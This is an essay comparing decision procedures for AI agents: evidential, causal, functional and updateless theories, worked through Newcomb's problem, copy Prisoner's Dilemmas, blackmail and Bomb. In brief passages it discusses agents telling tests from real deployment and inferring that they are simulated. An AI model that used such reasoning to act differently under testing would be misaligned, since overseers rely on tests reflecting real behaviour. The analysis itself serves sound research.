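# Decision procedures for AI agents: updateless, proof-based and rival designs compared

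## Why choosing is hard for an agent that can be predicted, copied or read

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and philosophers, statisticians and economists have since developed it into a standard account of rational choice. A decision procedure is a rule or program that applies such an account to an agent's situation and returns an action. For most of the subject's history, the agent was a human being, and theorists could assume that other people saw the person's actions but not the reasoning behind them.

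An AI agent is a program. Its developers can copy it, read its code and run it in advance to see what it will do, and other people or programs may act on that information. Standard rules for choosing can then give poor results, and two well-regarded rules can lead to opposite choices. Philosophers have argued since 1969 over a puzzle of this kind, Newcomb's problem. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it observed anything. Researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then tried to make that idea precise, partly through proof-based agents, which choose by searching for mathematical proofs about the results of their own actions.

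### Utility, policies and priors

When a program routes a delivery van, the parcel can arrive on time, late or never. A utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent (or whoever sets its goals) prefers an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual way to set these numbers, which uses lotteries. Suppose "never" has utility 0 and "on time" has utility 10. If the van's owner is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 60% chance of "on time" and a 40% chance of "never", then "late" has utility 6. The choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, so only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful.

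The short road gets the parcel there on time unless the road has flooded, and then the parcel never arrives. The long road always gets the parcel there late. Before any news comes in, the program assigns a flood a 20% probability. This starting assignment of probabilities is its prior. The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 for the short road and 6 for the long one.

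Suppose the agent can also observe the reading of a roadside sensor, which is either "wet" or "dry" and is right 90% of the time. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, so with two readings and two roads there are four policies. By the prior, "short if dry, long if wet" has an expected utility of 8.76, always taking the short road has 8, always taking the long road has 6, and "long if dry, short if wet" has 5.24.

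The program could also wait for the reading and then revise its probabilities. After "wet", the chance of a flood rises to about 69% and the short road is worth only 3.1, so the program takes the long road, as the best policy prescribes. The two methods lead to the same action here because neither the flood nor the sensor depends on how the program would respond to a reading. They can lead to different actions once somebody forecasts that response.

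### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Neal (2026) presents this version in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A participant faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor has examined the participant. If the predictor expected the participant to take only the opaque box, it put the million in; if it expected the participant to take both, it left the box empty. The predictor is reliable but cannot see the future, and nobody can alter the boxes once the participant starts to deliberate. Utility is proportional to dollars.

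| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about people who take one box and also about people who take both. The first group then averages $900,000 and the second $101,000. Supporters of one-boxing conclude that it is better to be someone who takes one box. The predictor doesn't need to be very good, because one-boxers average more at any accuracy above 50.05%.

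The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed. If the million is there with probability *q*, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but they treat *q*, the probability that the box is full, differently. The one-box calculation varies *q* with the choice because the choice is evidence about the prediction, while the two-box calculation holds *q* fixed because the choice does not cause the prediction. Evidential decision theory turns the first approach into a general rule, and causal decision theory does the same with the second.

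*Newcomb's Problem*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Nozick's remark that people divided almost evenly on the problem and that each half thought the other was being silly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 31% of 1,071 philosophers favoured one box and 39% two. Among 48 decision theorists, the preference for two boxes was stronger, at 73% to 21%.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

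In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the players two identical deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Each program has the information that the other is its copy.

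The argument for defecting is that if the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better by one unit whatever *p* is. The argument for cooperating is that identical programs in identical situations produce identical outputs, so one player cannot get 3 while the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

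The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma between players who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them, with the other player's move replacing the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sides with defection and calls cooperating with such a twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does not cause one. The problem does not require perfect copying. If the other player matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperators average more than defectors whenever the match rate is above 75%, a much higher threshold than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem.

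Soares and Fallenstein point out that what a programmer should do depends on when they act. A programmer who can edit one of the copies after the copying should make it defect, because the edit leaves the other copy unchanged. A programmer writing the code that both copies will run should make it cooperate. Neither verdict is very controversial, but it is hard to say which programmer's position a running program is in when it works out its own move.

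### An agent inside a program

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote about these questions on the web forum LessWrong, found a way to state them with nothing left vague. In Slepnev (2010), *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, and again in Slepnev (2011), *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the whole world is a program that returns a utility, and the agent is a smaller program that the world-program calls. With U() for the world and A() for the agent, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

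```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == "one" else 0    # the prediction
    if A() == "one":                           # the choice
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

In the copy Prisoner's Dilemma, an even shorter program U() returns the payoff for the pair of moves A() and A(). Slepnev lets A() read the source code of both programs, so the agent has all the information about how its world works.

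But U() takes no inputs, which Nesov (2010) points out is odd in *Controlling Constant Programs*. In an ordinary control problem, the outcome depends on an input that can be varied. Here the code alone, which includes the code of A(), determines what U() returns. A() is deterministic, so it takes exactly one action. If it returns "one", no run of the program ever returns "two", and asking what would have happened if it had is a little like asking what would follow if seven were even. Yet a procedure that compares actions has to answer that question for every action except the one it takes.

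A natural reply is to replace A() with "two" in the code and run the result, but the result depends on which of the two calls is replaced. If both are replaced, U() returns 1,000. If only the second is replaced, the one that represents the physical act of choosing, the prediction stays at "one" and U() returns 1,001,000. Deciding which calls to replace therefore raises the same disagreement as Newcomb's problem itself. Real environments also don't mark where the agent's algorithm appears. A predictor may run the algorithm rewritten in another programming language, or use a rough model that is right four times in five, and then it is far from clear what to replace.

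Another reply is to ask what one can prove. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms with rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Peano arithmetic, the usual example, has axioms about the counting numbers, addition, multiplication and induction. One can encode a program's text and each step of its run as numbers, which turns a claim such as "A() returns one" into a statement of arithmetic. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, and a computer can check it. The same encoding works for proofs, as Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, so the system can also express statements about what it can prove.

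Here is such a proof in outline. If A() returns "one", the first line of U() sets the opaque box to 1,000,000, the test on the next line succeeds, and U() returns 1,000,000. A similar argument shows that if A() returns "two", U() returns 1,000. Neither proof requires looking inside A().

Other statements of that form also have proofs. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. If A() in fact returns "one", then "if A() returns two, U() returns 42" is true, and so is the same sentence with five billion in place of 42. Slepnev's own example is that a different choice would have made Santa appear. Such sentences are provable too, because writing out the run of A() step by step proves that it does not return "two". Truth and provability alone therefore cannot distinguish the sensible answer, 1,000, from the silly ones. Conditional probability has a similar problem, because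 it divides by the probability of the action, which is zero when the agent is certain not to take it.

The agent needs a logical counterfactual, which is an account of what would follow if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not actually give. People seem able to reason this way, but turning that ability into a definition is hard. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, a conjecture that, if true, would make many seemingly hard problems easy to solve. One can sensibly describe how internet encryption would then fail, and the description would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ.

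### Why software meets these cases

Many philosophers have doubted that any of this could arise. Neal quotes Arif Ahmed's view that Newcomb's problem describes a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person", but disagrees. Neal describes predictors that could work on people today by exploiting statistical patterns, and recommends taking both boxes in those cases. Near-perfect prediction of a human being, on Neal's analysis, would require simulating the person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. The person could not then tell whether they were the original or the simulation, so Neal recommends taking one box, because the person's choice may cause that box to be filled.

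Simulating a program only requires running its code. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists things that can happen to AI agents but hardly ever happen to people: others can run many copies of an agent, erase its memory, inspect its source code, and place it in a simulation that it cannot tell from the real setting. Developers do much of this in routine testing. They can give an agent the same task a thousand times, each time with no memory of the earlier runs, and use the results to forecast well what it will do in use. Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their own system will cooperate with them, which is enough to put the system in a Newcomb-like position.

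Copies also interact with each other. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that interacting agents already often run on the same family of language models, or on the same system, partly because users all pick from the few most capable ones. Game theory normally assumes that separate players decide independently, but for such agents that assumption needs an argument.

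Exact copies will still be uncommon. As Kundu and colleagues note, two language-model agents would have to share the base model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the prompt. Partial resemblance is the more realistic case, and the 75% threshold above is a reminder that a little resemblance may change nothing. A prediction also matters only if somebody acts on it in a way that affects the agent's goals. (Whether trained models follow anything that deserves the name of a decision procedure is a further doubt.)

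### The case for an ideal procedure

No real system will compute the expected utility of every action in a complete model of the world. It will use heuristics that usually do well enough. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the ideal procedure is still worth defining, because a heuristic has to approximate something. Someone who cannot define the best decision, even by a process too slow to run, is probably not ready to build a program that looks for it.

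The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. Brute force cannot find the best tour of a very large map, but every tour has a length that doesn't depend on which program proposed it, so approximate methods can be ranked. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post pointed out that choice inside U() has no such independent measure, because "what would happen if I did X" depends on the program making the choice. Without a definition of "what would happen", there is no agreed score, and a method may closely approximate the wrong thing. For example, if defecting against one's copy is a mistake, an agent that better approximates a rule that defects will make that mistake more reliably.

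Testing does not fill the gap. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to produce an oscillating circuit, used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Simulating the board would not have led the experimenters to expect this. Designers also cannot leave the repair to a clever enough system, because the system would judge any proposed repair with its existing, flawed procedure.

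This is a good argument for wanting a definition, but it does not show that one exists. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge this. They discuss the possibility that robust heuristics will be needed before anyone has the theory, and they are not sure that questions about logically impossible actions have a general answer. Engineers have also built very capable systems without a definition. A definition would be useful mainly in situations nobody has tested, because without one there is no way to say whether the system has made an error.

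The designer of a decision procedure must first decide what counts as success, since one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether average winnings are the right measure. The designer then decides how the procedure estimates an action's consequences, and next whether it chooses single actions or whole policies. After that, the designer must choose between reasoning by proof and by probability, and finally set the prior and decide how far evidence may move the agent away from it.

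## How to judge a decision procedure

There are two common ways to judge a decision procedure. Academic philosophers mostly treat decision theory as advice, so they take an agent already in a situation and ask whether the procedure picks the right action for it. People who think about building AI agents tend to treat it as design, so they imagine building many agents that use the procedure and ask how well those agents do across all the situations they meet.

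The two approaches can conflict sharply over blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000 to keep a secret whose publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer sends the demand only after forecasting that the victim will pay, and the forecasts are right 99.9% of the time. Once the demand has arrived, paying saves $990,000, so the advice is to pay. But agents built to pay lose $9,990 on average, because they nearly always receive a demand. Agents built to refuse lose $1,000 on average, because they receive one only when the forecast is wrong.

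The designer's answer depends on the size of the demand and how often the blackmailer's forecasts are wrong. If the blackmailer demanded only $1, agents built to pay would lose about $1 each, while agents built to refuse would still lose $1,000 on average. Refusal would then be the better design only if the blackmailer made fewer than about one error per million forecasts.

### Putting a procedure into a problem

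A designer needs some way to work out what happens when a given procedure meets a given problem. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless decision theory, defines a decision problem as a function. Its input is a decision procedure. Its output is a world, meaning a record of what happened, together with a utility. The function may involve chance. It can run the procedure several times, each time supplying some beliefs and a list of available actions, but it cannot read the procedure's code. The blackmail problem looks like this:

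```
def blackmail(procedure):
    forecast = procedure("demand received")
    if random() < 0.001:                 # the blackmailer errs
        forecast = opposite(forecast)
    if forecast == "refuse":
        return "no demand sent", 0
    if procedure("demand received") == "pay":
        return "demand paid", -10000
    return "secret published", -1000000
```

Some well-known problems, such as the smoking lesion problem, are hard to write this way. In that problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, that everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and that cancer costs 100 units of utility while smoking adds 1. Evidential decision theory (EDT), applied naively, treats smoking as evidence of the lesion. It gives smoking an expected utility of 1 − 80 = −79 and abstaining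 −20, so the agent abstains. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent reasons that smoking cannot affect the lesion and adds one unit either way, so it smokes.

If everyone in the population uses CDT, they all smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. If half of them have it, then half of the smokers have it, and the 80% figure is false. The figure could still be true of other people, but then a CDT agent should not apply it to itself. Either way, a CDT agent with accurate beliefs cannot face the problem as described. EDT agents can't either, because they would all abstain.

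The story works better if the lesion acts through the agent's desires, but then an agent that notices its urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so an EDT agent can smoke too. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, points out that it can fail if the agent cannot observe its own urges or takes its evidence from agents who decide in a similar way. Casper also describes a variant in which the defence fails even if the agent knows its urges perfectly. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that it either has the lesion and will smoke, or does not have the lesion and will not smoke. An EDT agent then abstains. CDT agents do fit into this variant, since the predictor can truthfully give this message to those who have the lesion.

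David Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent would never face the original problem, but thought decision theory should also guide agents who know themselves imperfectly. That is reasonable to ask of a theory that gives advice, but a designer has less reason to ask it, because a bad result may come from the agent's false beliefs rather than its decision procedure.

Demski uses "calibration" to mean that beliefs fit the problem, and offers two versions. Under one, a problem is observation-calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs supplied at each call match the problem's own probabilities given what the agent observes at that call. Observations with probability zero are exempt. The blackmail problem meets this condition, but the smoking lesion problem does not for CDT.

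Subjective-state calibration requires that, among the occasions when an agent has a particular set of beliefs, something it believes with 70% confidence is true 70% of the time. The blackmail code fails this test if the agent is sure during the forecast that a demand has arrived, because the blackmailer has not sent one yet. To pass, the agent must believe only that it seems to have received a demand, and must assign the right probability to being part of a forecast. It may then have an ordinary causal reason to refuse, because refusing during the forecast prevents the demand.

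The choice of test affects which procedures look good. Observation calibration allows predictors to predict what an agent would do after events that never happen, as in transparent-box versions of Newcomb's problem. Updateless procedures do well in such cases. Subjective-state calibration gives updateful agents the information they need to do well too, but it requires a controversial rule for counting several calls within one run. Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, but allows that the two may be equally general.

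Updateless procedures, unlike CDT and EDT, also need their own prior, because the problem supplies only the agent's current beliefs. Real agents are often badly miscalibrated, even after a lot of learning. Assuming calibration is a simplification that lets a designer score how an agent chooses separately from how it learns.

### Fair problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the function its decision computes, wherever that function is computed. They believe FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT on all fair problems. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate, and its payoff depends only on what it does in that problem, not on how it thinks.

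Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because anyone can invent a world that punishes one named theory. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a paper on FDT, does so in a post about it, *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone who gives FDT agents a choice between bad and worse options and gives CDT agents great ones. An engineer in that world would be wise not to build an FDT agent, but this is no evidence that FDT agents choose badly, because a CDT agent that took the same actions would receive a different payoff. The definition of fairness rightly excludes this world. So does Demski's definition of a decision problem, because the function has no access to which theory the procedure uses.

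Other cases are harder to exclude. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a predictor who gives a million dollars to agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This predictor responds to behaviour, but in a different problem from the one the agent is facing. The words "in that problem" exclude this case, but Demski's definition alone does not, because the function may call the procedure with any beliefs. In another case, the environment contains a copy of an FDT agent and fines everyone who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on actions, yet the FDT agent always pays it and a CDT agent may escape it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they cannot yet say exactly which problems are fair.

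There is also disagreement about whether Newcomb's problem itself is fair. Schwarz notes that causal theorists can call it unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent does not control. Bentham's Bulldog considers it as unfair as a world that punishes agents for following a particular theory. But the two cases differ, because Newcomb's predictor rewards any two agents alike if they would make the same choice, whatever their reasons. In that sense Newcomb's problem is fair. A causal theorist can accept this and still deny that payoffs in fair problems settle which choice is rational.

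### Imposing a theory on a whole population

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that writers often declare one theory better than another without defining a measure of performance, and proposes one. The score of a decision theory *d* is E(U(*d*)), the average utility people would have if a legislator made the whole population follow *d*, perhaps through education.

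Sjölander calculates this score with structural equations, which describe how each variable depends on its causes. One variable is the theory a person follows. To impose a theory, one deletes the equation for that variable and sets it to *d* for everyone. The main results rest on two assumptions:

- People have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory tells them to compare.
- The theory a person follows affects their utility only through the action they take.

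Under these assumptions, all CDT agents in the population take the same action, and so do all EDT agents. CDT scores at least as well as any theory that leads everyone to the same action, including EDT. In the smoking example, where half the population carries the lesion, imposing CDT gives an average of 1 − 50 = −49 and imposing EDT gives −50.

This comparison puts EDT at a disadvantage because its followers use statistics from the existing, mixed population, which stop being true once everyone follows EDT. Suppose that all of them abstain, apart from a few who smoke by accident. Half of these accidental smokers have the lesion, the same proportion as in everyone else. An EDT agent with the new statistics would not treat smoking as evidence of the lesion, so it would smoke. The theorem is valid, but part of CDT's advantage here comes from giving EDT agents outdated beliefs.

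Sjölander also proves that a new theory, personal decision theory, is optimal under the same assumptions. Its followers choose the action that maximises their own utility, rather than the population's average utility. Suppose 60% of people are better off smoking and 40% abstaining, with utility 1 for the better choice and 0 for the worse. CDT agents all smoke and average 0.6, while followers of personal decision theory each choose correctly and average 1. But the first assumption gives these people perfect knowledge of how each action would turn out for them, and CDT agents with the same knowledge would also choose correctly. Sjölander suspects that some authors have always meant CDT in this personal sense.

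Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption. If the predictor can detect signs of the theory a person follows, such as eye movements or neural activity, the theory affects the prediction as well as the action. Let *x* be the small sum, *z* the large one, and Δ the increase in the probability of a two-box prediction when the legislator imposes CDT instead of EDT. CDT agents always gain *x* by taking both boxes but lose *z*Δ on average through the prediction. CDT therefore scores higher when Δ is less than *x*/*z*, and *x*/*z* is 0.001 for the usual sums.

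If the predictor is equally accurate about both groups, this is the same threshold as the 50.05% accuracy needed for one-boxers to earn more on average. But high accuracy does not guarantee a high Δ. A predictor who looks only at age, sex and education might be right about 90% of people today. Those predictions would not change if a legislator altered how people decide, so Δ would be zero and CDT would score higher. If the predictor runs the agent's code instead, Δ is close to 1 and EDT scores higher. A designer using this measure therefore needs to know what the prediction responds to, as well as how often it is right.

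Sjölander's model covers a single choice between two actions by people who act independently. It would need extending before it could score agents that interact with copies of themselves.

### Whether comparing payoffs begs the question

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects to the claim that FDT gets the most utility. He finds that Yudkowsky and Soares use "most utility" in several senses. Sometimes they compare averages over many repetitions of a problem, sometimes expected utility without saying from what point in time, and sometimes utility in possible worlds other than the agent's own. CDT and EDT also tell an agent to maximise expected utility, but they disagree with FDT about how to calculate it, so scoring them by FDT's calculation assumes that FDT is right.

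Schwarz makes a similar point with blackmail. Among agents who have already received a demand, those who follow CDT do much better than those who follow FDT. Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but thinks a better test is to compare results over a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. Schwarz adds that there is no neutral proof that this is the right test either.

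Demski replies that the updateless measure, expected utility calculated from the agent's own prior, is at least precise for a single agent facing a known sequence of chance events and choices. Casper adopts a related measure, whether a utility maximiser would commit in advance to using the theory. These replies address the complaint about vagueness, but they do not show that an agent already facing a choice should care about the measure.

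However, the comparison does not beg the question for a designer who acts before any prediction. The designer's choice of procedure causally affects the forecast, so even a designer who uses CDT will build agents that refuse to pay in the $10,000 blackmail case. This agreement between theories ends if the predictor has already made its forecast, because the designer is then in much the same position as an agent in front of the boxes.

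MacAskill also argues that the best procedure to install depends on what the world is like and would probably be a collection of rough rules, not any of the theories under discussion. This is a fair warning about practice, though a designer still needs a measure for choosing among rough rules. Schwarz suggests that designers could also make agents resist blackmail by changing what they care about. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather suffer the threatened harm than pay. But pride may also affect its other choices, which is a disadvantage if the designer wants it to pursue a fixed goal.

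Another example from Schwarz shows that the score can depend on how many agents the designer controls. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent in his place. A designer who can change only the son should make him choose not to have children, but a designer setting one rule for the whole family line might prefer miserable lives to none. Soares and Fallenstein's two programmers differ in the same way, because one edits a single copy and the other writes the code for both.

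### Choosing an option that is certain to be worse

MacAskill's other main objection starts from a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what each action will lead to, it should take the action with the highest utility. An agent following FDT violates this in a case called Bomb, where it must take one of two open boxes and takes the left one. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. It left a note saying that it had predicted the agent would take the right box. The predictor fails once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict the agent again.

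Under the prior, an agent built to take the left box has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning and almost always saves $100. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, and a designer who thinks it is can build an agent that takes the right box. Demski argues that this is the proper way to evaluate the case, because a decision problem should come with some account of how agents get into it, and here that includes the far more common runs in which there is no bomb.

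MacAskill responds with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Surely they should not order avocado because of their prior. Demski agrees, because the best policy according to the prior is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like. An updateless agent can use evidence in this way, and it departs from ordinary updating only when its response to one observation affects what happens in other cases.

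Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback, because agents that follow it can miss out on profitable bets. Suppose a predictor offers bets on a fair coin that pay $2 for a win and cost $1 for a loss, but pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid after losing. An agent that has just lost is certain that paying will leave it $1 poorer, so it refuses if it follows the principle. The predictor foresees this and pays the agent nothing when the agent wins. An agent that would pay after losing gains an average of 50 cents per bet.

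The description of Bomb does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees the same bomb and the same note, an agent disposed to take the left box should conclude that it is almost certainly the simulation and that taking the left box will keep the bomb out of the real one. Bentham's Bulldog rejects this argument because the simulation might not be conscious, in which case a conscious agent can tell that it is real, and because a selfish simulation would not care what happens to the original. The first objection is little help to a program that receives the same inputs in both settings. The second depends on the agent's goals, and a designer can give an agent a goal in the outside world that its simulation would share.

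Burning to death is still a bad outcome, and Guaranteed Payoffs remains very plausible as advice to someone who is certain that the bomb is real. Better results in other cases cannot help that person. But requiring designs to satisfy the principle rules out procedures that would do better in nearly every run.

### Separate questions about acts and agents

The theories may be compatible. A standard for right action can differ from a procedure for choosing, just as, in MacAskill's comparison, the rule that defines winning at chess differs from the rules of thumb that help people win. MacAskill's proposal, global CDT, applies causal expected utility separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. The right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma may then be to defect, while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because other people can recognise such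 a person. On this view, CDT is about rational acts and FDT is closer to an account of useful dispositions. Bentham's Bulldog likewise holds that decision theory is about rationality, not how to program an AI.

This explains why each side finds its own answer obvious. It is less helpful to a designer, because a program has to return a single action. A program that concludes defecting is the right act, and acts on that conclusion, will defect even if a cooperative program would have been the better one to build. Demski objects more generally that an agent is a set of decisions with a shared purpose, so a theory of agency should not have those decisions working against one another.

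A 2026 proposal separates the questions in another way, by keeping an ordinary theory of rational action and adding a theory of commitment. Most people agree that someone who can bind themselves in advance to refuse blackmail should do so if that will deter the blackmailer. The proposal extends this to a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Someone who makes this commitment will act much as an FDT agent does. They can regard paying the blackmailer as the rational act and still refuse, out of loyalty to their earlier plan. In Bomb, they would take the left box without believing that this could change the past.

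That proposal makes FDT's recommendations easier to understand, but the phrase "would have been good to commit to" needs a definition. Whether a commitment would have been good depends on when we imagine the agent making it and what the agent believed then, which again raises the problem of choosing a prior. The timing of the actual commitment also matters, because it cannot influence predictions already based on the agent's earlier self. The proposal treats this as a minor problem for people, since hardly anyone has predicted them so precisely, but that reason may not apply to a program whose developers kept and tested earlier versions. If agents that use CDT would want to make this commitment, CDT is also not reflectively stable, meaning that an agent using it would want to replace it.

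## Estimating what an action leads to: evidence, causes and logical dependence

To choose between actions, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it took each one. EDT, CDT and FDT all take the action with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use in calculating it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares present the three theories as rival ways of defining the same probability term in one formula.

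### Three formulas

Let V be the agent's utility, OBS what it observes and ACT what it does. E(V | ...) is the average value of V given whatever follows the bar. An agent that has observed *x* takes the action *a* that makes its own version of this average as large as possible:

```
EDT:   E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)
CDT:   E(V | OBS = x, do(ACT = a))
FDT:   E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))
```

An EDT agent conditions on the action. It treats "I do *a*" like any other evidence and revises the probability of everything correlated with it. This requires only a set of probabilities, P.

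A CDT agent intervenes on the action. It also needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The operation do(ACT = *a*), due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, cuts the arrows into the action, sets the action to *a* and recalculates the probabilities of everything downstream. Everything else keeps its old probability. For example, seeing a barometer fall makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand does not.

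An FDT agent also intervenes, but on a different variable. Its graph, G, includes the outputs of mathematical functions as well as physical events, and the variable FDT(P, G, *x*) is the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent sets that output to *a* and recalculates everything that depends on it, which may include the actions of copies and the forecasts of good predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. Their example is two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on what the sum is. If both calculators are pink by coincidence, imagining one in a different color gives no reason to imagine the other changed too.

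FDT grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky published in 2010. A timeless agent also chooses as if setting the output of its own computation, but it first updates its probabilities on what it has observed. An FDT agent uses the observation only to determine which output it is setting. The two theories agree on the standard Newcomb problem but can disagree when a predictor responds to what the agent would do after a particular observation.

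Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* compares the main versions of CDT and argues that they all rest on claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the probability that it would result from the action. Lewis instead lists hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the agent's present actions, and weights the action's value under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability. He does not revise those probabilities in light of the action itself.

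The versions can differ over chance events. Suppose a bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land if someone took the bet. Then "the bettor would lose $99" and "the bettor would lose $100" are both false. Gibbard and Harper's sum gives each statement probability zero, so it values the bet at zero, the same as not betting. Lewis's version uses only the chances, so it correctly gives an expected loss of $99.50. Nothing below depends on this difference.

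The agent computes all these averages from its own model of the world, which may be wrong. Sjölander gives that model a separate variable to distinguish beliefs from facts. If the model is accurate, the three formulas agree whenever everything correlated with the action is an effect of it. They can disagree in Newcomblike problems, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes as cases where an action is evidence about the world beyond what it causes.

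### The sums for two standard problems

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box. If it takes only that box, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both boxes, the opaque box is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

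A CDT agent uses the same probability, *p*, that the box is full when it calculates the expected value of taking one box and of taking both, so taking both comes out $1,000 ahead. An agent that understands its own reasoning will also expect the predictor to have foreseen that it would take both, so it will set *p* at about 1%. It then expects $10,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes both and averages $11,000.

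An FDT agent calculates the same values as the EDT agent, because setting the output of its decision function changes both the action and the prediction. The same pattern holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, where *p* is the probability that the copy cooperates.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × *p* | $990,000 |
| Newcomb: take both | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 | $11,000 |
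| Copy: cooperate | 2 | 2*p* | 2 |
| Copy: defect | 1 | 2*p* + 1 | 1 |

EDT and FDT give the same numbers for different reasons. An EDT agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that the copy cooperates, while an FDT agent treats both acts of cooperation as results of one computation. Telling the theories apart requires a case where the action is evidence about something that does not depend on the agent's computation.

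### Evidential blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein constructed such a case. An AI agent trades on the stock market and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known to be honest finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher can read the agent's code and predict perfectly whether it would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this rule and asks for the money.

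| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Gets the message, loses $100m | No message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150m | $0.6m |

Once the message has arrived, an EDT agent considers only the two cells in which it receives the message. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying does not prevent a scandal. The researcher can foresee this and collects $100 million in 99.6% of cases.

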